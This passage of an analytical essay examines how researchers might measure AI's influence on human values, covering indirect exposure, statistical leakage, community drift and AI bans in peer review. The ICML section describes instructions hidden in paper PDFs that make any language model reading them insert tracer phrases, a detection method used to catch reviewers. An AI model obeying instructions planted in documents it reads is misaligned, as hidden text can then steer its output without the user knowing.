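Refusals make the effect harder to detect. Suppose 30 percent of the people who receive the offer give up AI, and doing so changes their scores by 6 points. The average for that half changes by only 1.8 points. Dividing 1.8 by 0.3 recovers the 6 points if the offer has no effect on those who refuse it and nobody in the other half gives up AI. But on an index with a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 1.8-point difference takes about 1,940 people in each half, compared with 175 if everyone complied.

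About 580 people would then be abstaining. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users in their two-week trial, paying them for a year would cost about $1.2 million, and people might well want more per week for a whole year. As in that trial, the estimate would apply only to people who accept the offer. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which would probably bring in some of those who would otherwise decline. This design may suit a study of programming speed better than one of lasting changes in values.

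Researchers could also study non-users who don't know how to use AI, teaching a random half of them to use a chatbot and the rest a few years later. The people still waiting would serve as a reference population, and the study would measure the effect of starting to use AI rather than stopping. The results would apply to people who come to AI late and need help with it, most of whom are probably older than the typical user.

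## How AI influence reaches people who do not use it

Someone who never uses a chatbot may still read a newspaper article drafted by AI, or hear a chatbot's arguments from a sister who uses one every day. If this indirect influence changes the values of a reference population, researchers will misjudge how much AI has changed its users. Weighting and random assignment don't solve this problem because they address differences between the groups, not contact between them.

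### Search results, news and the web

Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of American adults read these summaries, while 49 percent used chatbots. At least 11 percent of adults therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of those who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports that 38 percent of people aged 65 and over read them. Only 23 percent of that age group use chatbots. Researchers who asked only about chatbots would count people who read the summaries but don't use chatbots as not exposed to AI.

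*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the newest large measurement of web text, sampled more than 5 million pages and estimated that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8 percent for English-only pages, 29.5 percent for .com sites and about 6 percent for American government and university sites (.gov and .edu).

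*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Both studies used the same web archive and detection program, but Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the program's errors. That correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written pages, it would have to miss about 70 percent of AI-written pages to report 10 percent when the true share was 32.8 percent. The studies probably also differ in how much AI editing they count.

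Estimates of AI use in online writing differ less than they seem to when they cover only new material. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found about half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Even if that share stays steady, the total amount of AI-generated text online can keep rising as new pages are added.

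These figures are based on the number of pages and don't measure how many people read them. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6 percent of pages from the most-linked sites. Much of the AI text on the web may therefore have few readers.

Newspapers are a better guide to what non-users read. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector flagged 9.1 percent of 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. At the smaller papers' rate, someone who reads ten articles has about a 62 percent chance of seeing at least one with AI text. A rural community that avoids the internet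 but takes the local paper may therefore see more AI-written news than a subscriber to a national daily.

Much of this text is unlikely to change anyone's values. The detector flagged about 28 percent of weather reports, the highest rate, and about 5 percent of articles about religion or crime. Opinion pieces matter more, and in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles. Senators and governors wrote some of the flagged pieces. Readers could seldom have known, since only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

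### Friends, employers, teachers and clergy

People whose views have been changed by a chatbot can pass those views on to people who don't use one. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted what people wrote and then what they believed, often without their noticing. Someone who drafts a memo this way may send colleagues the AI's framing and later defend it in conversation as their own.

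A friend may also be more persuasive than the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested persuasion between strangers but notes that existing relationships can make a message unusually effective. The Amish men who phone ChatGPT from work could repeat its answers to families and neighbours who trust them.

Some people are exposed to AI without any conversation about it. About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, which others in the household can hear. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on how one person's assistant can affect colleagues, friends and strangers nearby.

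Gottfried and colleagues report that 38 percent of employed Americans use chatbots for some tasks at work. These workers' customers and staff receive the resulting emails, contracts and instructions even if they do not use AI themselves.

Teachers, clergy and officials are employees too, and each addresses many people. If teachers use chatbots at work as often as other employees, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one of a pupil's six teachers does. A pastor who drafts a sermon with a chatbot could pass on the chatbot's wording and moral emphasis to 200 listeners at once, backed by the pastor's own authority. The evidence for these routes is mostly indirect. For example, the share of AI text on government websites rose from 2.5 percent in early 2024 to 5.8 percent in August 2026, but a website is a rough guide to the letters an office sends.

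### Traces in spoken English

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a chatbot's words, because writers can simply paste them in. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses more often than human writers do. They identified these words by having OpenAI's models edit human-written texts and comparing the results with the originals, and "delve" stood out most.

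The current version of their paper covers podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept 824,634 episodes that appeared to be unscripted conversation, about 737,000 hours. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its frequency closely matched the word's before ChatGPT's release. They then used the mix's frequency after the release to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

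Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than predicted (confidence interval 22 to 63 percent). The excess was 32 percent in education podcasts, narrowly missing statistical significance, and 31 percent in business podcasts. There was a weak rise of 9 percent in a sample from all categories and a fall of 7 percent in sports podcasts.

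Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most strongly preferred, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, relative to their controls, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates before the real one, they found no such acceleration.

Use of "delve" later fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 percent below its estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in the sample from all categories. By then, newer models had stopped overusing the word, and the press had made it notorious as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use remained elevated.

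The same paper reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used a given word 58 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23 percent if it had used the alternative. Only 3 percent had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

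Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a smaller collection, 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, and compared episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, 5 of them by a statistically significant amount: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23 percent, while use of 87 synonyms rose by 3 percent, which was not significant. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but the word is so rare that this increase was not significant either.

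Anderson and colleagues call the change moderate and selective, and say that "there is no counterfactual". Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and "align" may have become more common because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. The researchers write that establishing the cause would require following speakers for years and recording their AI use, their exposure to AI-written language and their choice of words.

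Yakura and colleagues use synthetic controls to estimate how people would have spoken without ChatGPT. Together with the experiment, these controls make a fairly strong case that ChatGPT changed how people speak. They don't show how much of the change reached non-users, because nobody recorded which podcast speakers used ChatGPT. The paper supports second-hand spread with a simulation of 2,000 speakers, in which a single source connected to at most a tenth of them also changed the word choices of speakers with no connection to it. People can also start using a word such as "meticulous" without adopting any opinions from ChatGPT.

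The synthetic controls also have a weakness that matters for reference populations. They work only if ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this.

### How leakage hides AI's effect

Statisticians call this problem interference. Comparing a treated group with an untreated one is reliable only if the treatment does not affect the untreated group. For example, if most people in a town are vaccinated against measles, the others seldom catch it either. A researcher who compared the two groups would find few cases in both and might conclude that the vaccine does little.

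A simple model gives a sense of the possible error for AI. Suppose AI has moved its users' average by a points. Each non-user gives a weight s to other people's views and 1 − s to their own starting view, which contains no AI influence. (In earlier formulas, s stood for other differences between the groups.) A share h of each non-user's contacts are AI users and the rest are other non-users. If l is the number of points by which AI has indirectly moved the non-users, then once their views settle,

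l = s × (h × a + (1 − h) × l)

Solving for l gives l = c × a, where c is the share of AI's influence that leaks in:

c = sh / (1 − s + sh)

With s = 0.6 and h = 0.3, c is 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. Non-users absorb 18 percent of the influence directly from AI users and the other 13 percent from one another.

Difference-in-differences measures a − l, the true effect minus the part that reaches the reference population, which equals (1 − c) × a. In the example about ageing parents, the estimate was 6 points. If the reference population has absorbed 31 percent of the effect, the true effect is 6/0.69, or about 8.7 points. AI influence would then account for 2.7 points of the reference population's own 4-point rise, and only 1.3 points would have happened anyway.

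The weights in this example are assumptions, and the leakage depends heavily on them:

| Weight given to others (s) | 5% of contacts use AI | 30% use AI | 60% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 31% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 73% | 84% |

A close-knit group whose members give each other's views a weight of 0.9 absorbs as much AI influence when 5 percent of their contacts use AI as a looser group does when 30 percent do. This is a concern for strict religious communities, whose members may know few AI users but pay close attention to one another. Views in such a group also take longer to settle, so an early survey would find less AI influence than a later one.

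The model assumes that non-users always move toward AI users. The fall in the use of "delve" suggests that they sometimes move away. If AI moved its users by 6 points and non-users reacted by moving 1 point in the opposite direction, researchers comparing the two groups would measure a 7-point gap and overstate AI's effect on its users.

### How to detect leakage

Researchers could record conversations in a reference population and count the words that current AI models overuse, along with synonyms for comparison. If only the overused words became more common, that would suggest that AI-shaped language was reaching the population. But this method requires many hours of recordings. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" occurred about three times per million words before 2022, or roughly once in 38 hours of talk, so researchers would have to combine the counts for many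 words. They would also have to update the list with each generation of models. And counting English words would reveal little about Amish families, who speak a German dialect at home.

Vocabulary also doesn't reveal AI ideas that people have put into their own words. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could recognise such ideas in stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI's in 98 percent of these stories, and the other leading commercial models did so in 30 to 80 percent. Researchers could apply the same test to a community's sermons, letters and newsletters. It would probably work less well on an opinion that had passed through several conversations, because the writers in the test worked directly from the model's ideas.

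A contact diary would help to estimate h. For a week or two, members would write down whom they talked to, what they read and whether AI was involved. Members often won't know whether it was. Even in Pew's survey, 10 percent of adults weren't sure whether they had read an AI search summary. If diaries suggest that 30 percent of contacts use AI, but members missed a third of the AI users they met, h is 0.45 and the corrected effect is about 10 points instead of 8.7. Interviewing some of the contacts would reduce this error.

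Researchers could also compare groups at different distances from AI users. Yakura and colleagues did something similar with podcast categories increasingly remote from science and technology, and the rise in "delve" generally weakened with distance. For values, suppose only 10 percent of a second reference population's contacts are AI users. If the true effect is 8.7 points and s is 0.6, comparing AI users with this group gives an estimate of about 7.6 points, versus 6 for the first group. A larger estimate with the more distant group would suggest leakage.

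The two results can even replace a guess about s. In the model,

1 / (measured effect) = (1/a) × (1 + h × s/(1 − s))

so plotting the left side against h gives a straight line. Extending the line to h = 0 gives 1/a, here 1/8.7. This works only if the two groups give the same weight to other people and would have changed alike without AI, which becomes less likely the further apart they live. It also takes many people. The two reference populations differ by about 1.6 points, and detecting that on an index with a standard deviation of 20 takes roughly 2,600 people in each, compared with 175 for the original 6 points.

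### Why researchers cannot isolate a group completely

In the model, leakage stops only if people ignore one another or have no contact with AI users. The second condition would exclude most researchers. A survey team brings its own views, and its questions may introduce ideas that a community had never discussed, especially if someone used a chatbot to draft the questions. Published results can also reach the people they describe.

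Researchers could reduce this contact by training members of the community as interviewers, using paper questionnaires written without AI, and visiting rarely. They could also measure the effect of their visits by surveying a random half of the villages every year and the rest only at the beginning and end. If the villages surveyed every year ended up with values closer to those of AI users than the other villages did, the visits would be a likely cause. But with fewer visits, researchers would have fewer chances to notice changes in the group and learn why they happened.

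Complete isolation would also make the comparison worse. Cutting off newspapers and visitors would keep out AI influence, but it would also keep out news of the events to which both groups should respond. It may be better to accept a little AI influence and correct for it. If s is 0.6 and 5 percent of contacts use AI, a true effect of 8.7 points would be measured as 8.1, which is a small error compared with the others in such a study.

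## How values change inside insulated communities

A community's values would change after 2022 even if AI never reached it. People leave, congregations split, and some families have more children than others. Any change from inside the community (internal drift) undermines the assumption of parallel trends.

### Founders and chance

Most Amish families came to America from the Palatinate, in Germany, in the eighteenth century. Another group came directly from Switzerland and Alsace in the mid-nineteenth century. Their descendants in Indiana still speak Swiss or Alsatian dialects instead of Pennsylvania German, mark their graves with plain wooden stakes, and yodel. Biologists call this a founder effect, because a new population starts with whatever its few founders happen to bring.

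If answers on the ageing-parents index had a standard deviation of 20 points in a large community, and 50 adults chosen at random left to start a new one, the new community's average would typically differ from the old one's by about 2.8 points. Real founders are often relatives and friends who already agree, so the difference may be larger. Founding can also narrow the range of views. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are more culturally diverse today.

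Difference-in-differences removes a founder effect that existed before the first survey, but it does not remove one that arises when a community splits during the study, as a Hutterite colony might.

Chance continues to change a community's values after its founding. Suppose half of the 60 adults in an Amish district hold some view, and each of 60 young people adopts the view of one adult picked at random. The share holding the view will typically rise or fall by about 6.5 percentage points in a generation, even if no one has found a better argument. In a country of 200 million adults, the same process would typically move it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

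### The dispute over Tasmania

The best-known model of cultural loss in small populations is about skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills because too few people were left to learn from. At one site, there were 3 stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared.

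In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. In each generation, the average skill changes by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having the best of N people to copy, which increases with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone outstanding. The skill survives only if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which requires

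N ≥ e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with an α/β of 7 needs about 620 learners to survive, and one with an α/β of 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners, after excluding children and older people from a population of 4,000 and assuming that men and women learned different crafts. An island with 800 learners would keep the first skill and slowly lose the second. In the model, the hardest skills are the ones lost, and they fade again if someone reinvents them. If skills were lost purely by chance, the losses would not be concentrated among the hardest ones, and people could later reinvent what they had lost.

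Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They write that the Tasmanians are known to have given up only one artifact, bone points, which were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making. In the model, the effect of population size also disappears if people copy only their parents or only the majority. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, six found that population size had no effect.

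Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census does not count. They also point out that the threshold stays the same if people mostly copy their parents but sometimes copy the most skilled. They cite several laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better. Vaesen and colleagues, in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), dismiss the Tasmanian effect as a red herring. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later experiment with paper planes, also went against the model. Designs improved over generations when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four.

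The model is therefore a weak basis for predicting that small communities will lose their culture. It also applies poorly to values, because nobody is the "most skilled" at believing that children should house their parents, so there is no such person to copy. It may apply better to the knowledge and skills that support a value, such as a long legal argument or the ability to read an old language. If so, a small group might keep a rule after forgetting the reasons for it, and a survey covering only the rule would not detect the loss.

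### Who leaves and who stays

People who disagree with a community are more likely to leave it, which changes the average view of those who remain. The strict Andy Weaver Amish keep about 97 percent of their children in the church, while the more evangelical New Order Amish keep about 50 to 65 percent.

Suppose the people who leave would have scored 10 points below their generation's average on the ageing-parents index. If 3 percent leave, the average of those who stay is 0.3 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If 40 percent leave, it is 6.7 points higher, which is more than the 6 points that the example attributes to AI, although nobody has changed their mind. (When so many leave, they probably differ less from the average than 10 points.)

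Both of these Amish groups began in schisms. In 1952, a dispute over shunning divided the Amish of Holmes County, and the stricter side took its name from Andrew J. Weaver, a minister who opposed what he called "drift", meaning movement toward mainstream society. The New Order was more permissive, at least on machinery. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the ministers had banned some modern farm machines that many districts were already using. In 1964, the bishops barred four districts from communion for not enforcing the rules, and by 1967 about a hundred families had left. In Ohio, the New Order movement began with a quarrel over which members could greet one another with a kiss.

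Which of these groups is stricter depends on the practice. The New Order forbids tobacco and alcohol, which the Andy Weaver Amish tolerate more than most Amish do. The Andy Weaver church was founded to resist drift, but its members have left farming faster than other Amish, and only 6 percent still farm.

A schism can distort a study more suddenly than the departure of individuals. If a community's average score is 50 and a third of its members, who average 40, leave together, the average of those who remain rises to 55. The split can also speed up later change. Two objectors can block a new rule in an Amish district, so when the objectors join another church, both groups are freer to diverge.

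### Birth rates

The Amish population has grown twenty times faster than the rest of the American population over the past century, according to *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015). Differences in family size also change the balance of views within a community. Suppose half the couples average 60 on the index and have seven children each, while the other half average 40 and have five. If children score the same as their parents, the next generation averages 51.7, up from 50.

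Retention matters in the same way. In 1994, the New Order Amish had two districts in Lancaster County, with about 60 households. Ten years later they had one district, with 21 households and almost no young people. As less strict groups like this one shrink, stricter groups make up more of the Amish population, so a survey of all Amish would show them becoming more conservative even if no district had changed its values.

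### Reaction against the outside world

Sometimes a community changes because it is determined not to become like its neighbours. In the early nineteenth century, as Jewish reformers changed the synagogue service, the Hungarian rabbi Moses Sofer popularised the slogan "the new is forbidden by the Torah", a pun on an old rule about eating newly harvested grain. Customs that earlier generations had treated more flexibly became binding for many of Sofer's followers, whose descendants are among today's Haredim.

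A community that rejects chatbots might similarly come to put more value on handwriting, memorisation or asking one's father for advice. Its regard for ageing parents might then rise because of AI, even though no member had ever used it. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one is an indirect influence of AI, and it would probably affect many abstaining communities at once.

### What happened to values in divided Germany

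From 1949 to 1990, Germany was split into a communist East and a capitalist West. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the German Socio-Economic Panel to compare East and West Germans' views on whether the state or private individuals should provide financial security for people such as the sick, the old and the unemployed.

In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to assign this responsibility mainly or entirely to the state. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under the two systems. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by roughly 4 to 7 points, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close in 20 to 40 years.

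The panel survey repeated the question in 2017, and the answers make that estimate look too optimistic. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap narrowed significantly only on support for the unemployed. At the same pace, the gap on support for the sick would take another 98 years to close, and the gap on care for people who need it another 208. Most of the narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. People who answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence after 2002.

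Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no clear difference by itself. If AI-shaped values are as durable, people who join a reference population after years of using chatbots could hold those values for decades and pass them on to children who have never used a chatbot.

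The German case is imperfect evidence. East and West already differed in some ways before the division, and millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, many of them presumably unhappy with the system. The first of these surveys also came seven years after reunification, when mass unemployment in the East could have made people want more from the state. And the two governments were pushing their citizens in different directions, so this was not internal drift. A gap of 15 to 18 points after about 45 years is between 3 and 4 points a decade, which is a rough guide to how fast the values of large populations can diverge under strong pressure.

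### Hanson's argument that the majority is drifting

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about drift outside the reference population than within it. He has developed his argument since the essay "Beware Cultural Drift", which his list *My Culture Posts* dates to April 2024. As *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises it, competition between species does more to produce useful adaptations than change within a species, and the same holds for cultures. In the past few centuries, thousands of local cultures have merged into a few very large ones, and famine and war now eliminate far fewer of the cultures that go wrong. The large cultures keep changing, but little tests whether the changes are good for them.

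Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports his prediction that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years and that the descendants of insular groups with many children, like the Amish and the Haredim, will eventually build a new civilisation. These groups are still under selection in his sense, because the ones that fail to raise and keep their children disappear.

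Critics reply that this extrapolates too far. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years or so, they would match the present American population in about 190 years, but they would have to find land or other work for everyone and keep their children from leaving. Critics also argue that societies can learn without collapsing. People noticed that plagues were killing them and developed vaccines, without waiting for a better-adapted culture to replace them. This kind of learning works less well for subtle or slow harms. Critics also question the word "drift", since the changes Hanson describes seem to have a direction.

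Even if Hanson is right about selection, selection favours whatever helps a group grow, whether or not it is true or just. A rule that keeps daughters out of college, for example, may raise the birth rate. So the survival of the Amish is not evidence that their values are a better standard for judging AI users.

The claim about the majority matters more for the comparison. Like the rising rents in the earlier example, drift in mainstream culture would change the values of AI users but not those of the Amish, and researchers would mistake the change for an effect of AI. Adding more reference populations would not correct this error, because it comes from changes among AI users that AI did not cause.

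### Why one community is not enough

In the example, AI users' scores rose 10 points and the reference population's rose 4, so the estimated effect of AI is 6 points. If 2 of the reference population's 4 points came from its own internal drift, AI users' scores would have risen only 2 points without AI, and the effect is 8. If internal drift instead lowered the reference population's score by 2 points, both groups' scores would have risen 6 points without drift or AI, and the effect is 4. Researchers studying a single community cannot tell these cases apart, because they see the same 4-point rise in both.

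With several communities, drifts in different directions partly cancel. If each community's internal drift has a standard deviation of 3 points and is independent of the others', the average drift of n communities has a standard deviation of 3/√n:

| Communities | Typical error from drift | Likely range for the 6-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 0 to 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 3 to 9 |
| 9 | 1 point | 4 to 8 |
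| 36 | 0.5 points | 5 to 7 |

The ranges cover about 95 percent of cases and leave out every other source of error. With one community, the data are barely enough to show that AI had any effect. With nine, the effect is fairly clear, and increasing the number from nine to 36 helps much less.

The 3-point drift is an assumption, but researchers with several communities could check it by measuring how much the changes vary between communities, after allowing for sampling error. If they survey 100 people in each community and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, sampling alone produces a spread of about 2 points. True drift of 3 points would then produce a total spread of about 3.6 points.

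Averaging fails when the communities drift together. If the correlation between any two communities' drifts is r, the typical error becomes

3 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the correlation between communities is r = 0.3, nine communities give an error of 1.8 points, compared with 1 point if they were independent, and even a thousand would not bring it below 1.6. Nine Amish districts in one county could easily be this correlated, because their members marry across districts and worry about the same land prices.

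Events that affect only the reference communities, such as a court ruling on religious schools or a joint campaign against chatbots, distort the comparison with AI users. A recession is harmless if it moves both groups equally. Averaging across communities also fails if their values tend to drift in the same direction. If nine strict communities each gain 2 points because their dissenters leave, their average is still 2 points too high.

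It would therefore be better to combine communities that would probably drift for different reasons, such as a few Amish districts, some Hutterite colonies, a secular town where few people use AI, and a holdout population. If they all changed by similar amounts, internal drift would be a less likely explanation. If scores rose by 6 points in the religious communities and 2 in the others, the average would still be 4, assuming equal numbers of each. But researchers should report the two results separately and find out why they differ before using either to estimate the effect of AI.

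## AI bans in peer review, courts, exams and journalism

An institution can ban AI from one task while leaving people free to use it elsewhere. A juror in England may use a chatbot for recipes, but commits a crime by asking it about the case. A student may revise with one and then take the exam without it. These bans are much less restrictive than the Amish or Gur rules, so they can cover thousands of ordinary people, including many who like AI.

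AI bans appeal to researchers because they supply human judgements on particular cases. If other people judge the same cases with AI's help, the cases can't explain any difference in the judgements. If the institution also decides at random who may use AI, self-selection can't explain it either. One conference has both had the same cases judged with and without AI and randomly assigned who could use it.

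### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026. In this field, conferences publish full papers and matter as much for careers as journals do. Before accepting a paper, ICML asks several other researchers to score and review it, a process called peer review.

In 2025 ICML banned all use of language models in reviewing. For 2026 it offered two policies. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except unintentionally through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, they could use one to understand the paper and to polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. In ICML's example of how to follow Policy B, the reviewer closes the model, writes down a judgement and the reasons for it, and returns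 to the model only to improve the wording.

Authors could require Policy A, the ban on LLMs, for their paper or allow either policy, and reviewers stated which one they preferred. Before settling on this system, the organisers sent a survey to 500 past reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Of the 74 who answered, about 40 percent strongly preferred Policy A for their own reviewing, and about half would require it for their papers. At sign-up for the conference, only 16 percent of reviewers preferred Policy A, 34 percent preferred Policy B, and the rest would accept either. Authors required Policy A for 29 percent of papers. Those who cared most about a ban may have been more likely to answer the survey. A survey used to plan a holdout population is likely to overstate support in a similar way.

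### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper for any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in the review. It picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. People then checked every match by hand.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the check found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

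The heavier penalty relied on an older rule that every paper must nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose their own papers. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been nominated under this rule, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that they and their co-authors had submitted, about 2 percent of all submissions.

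ICML estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that it wrongly flagged any of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews. A program that recognises AI-written text by its style and wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing would have falsely accused up to 530 reviewers.

The method misses most breaches because it mainly catches people who give the whole file to a model and paste the answer into the review form. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

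For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process had ended, excluding those ICML had caught. Of the 732 who said they had reviewed under Policy A, 22.5 percent admitted using a language model. If these respondents were typical, about 2,400 Policy A reviewers broke the rule without being caught, and the hidden phrases exposed only about one offender in six. The share caught could be even lower, since some people won't admit a breach even anonymously.

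A third estimate is much higher. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Of the reviews by people whom ICML had randomly assigned to Policy A, it classified only 48 percent as human-written. Not all the others were breaches, because detectors make mistakes and Policy A allowed grammar checkers, some of which now use language models. But the estimates range from 1.5 percent of reviews to about half, even though this is the best-documented AI ban in any profession.

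The ban reduced model use. Under Policy B, 91.5 percent of reviewers reported using a model, four times the share under Policy A, which banned it. Those who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

### What the randomised comparison found

ICML randomised in two ways. First, it took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth to Policy A. It accepted 27.0 percent of the moved papers and 26.5 percent of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

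Second, it randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. This produced 940 papers with at least one review under each policy, the kind of comparison needed for a reference for human judgement. The scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under Policy B were about 5 to 7 percent longer across the two comparisons. The area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, rated these reviews slightly higher in the first comparison and no differently in the second.

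Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The effect of using AI is harder to pin down, because many people under Policy A used it and some under Policy B didn't. If the policy affects scores only by changing who uses AI, we can divide its effect by the difference in use, as in the earlier example of people who turn down an offer to give up AI. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of use we believe:

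| Source | AI use under A | AI use under B | Difference | Range for the effect of AI on a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 52% | 65% | 13 points | −0.52 to +0.55 |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to +0.10 |

Papers' average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so an effect of half a point would be large and an effect of a tenth would be small. The experiment is good evidence that AI hardly raises or lowers reviewers' scores on average if the survey is about right, but it provides little evidence either way if Pangram is right.

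An average can also hide shifts that cancel out, as happened with the chatbot that made strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter. The spread of papers' average scores was almost the same under both policies, which is mildly reassuring. It would be better to test whether reviewers who use AI agree more with one another about the same paper. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same or similar models, would make this likely, and ChatGPT alone made up 53 percent of the tools that reviewers named.

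Policy A also did not keep AI out of the final decisions. ICML gave area chairs no specific rules about language models, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked the model to combine the reviewers' opinions. AI may therefore have influenced decisions on papers in both groups, which would tend to make the groups' acceptance rates more similar.

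NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is running a volunteer experiment that should measure AI use better. Some reviewers work without AI, and others use a model with either minimal or more structured guidance. The organisers record all messages between the reviewers and the model, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. However, the record can't show whether someone in the no-AI group used a chatbot on their phone.

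### Disclosure at ICLR and confidentiality at the NIH

The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use language models but required them to say so, and held them responsible for any falsehoods in their reviews. When people complained about poor AI-written reviews, ICLR used detectors only to flag suspicious ones. It promised to act only where a person found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

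If people are honest, disclosure lets researchers identify which reviews involved AI, but it doesn't give them a human judgement to compare those reviews with. ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* provides one by requiring anyone who uses a model to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Researchers can then compare the same person's judgement of a paper before and after using AI. If a reviewer calls a result minor in their own notes and solid in the finished review, both the change and the conversation that led to it are on record.

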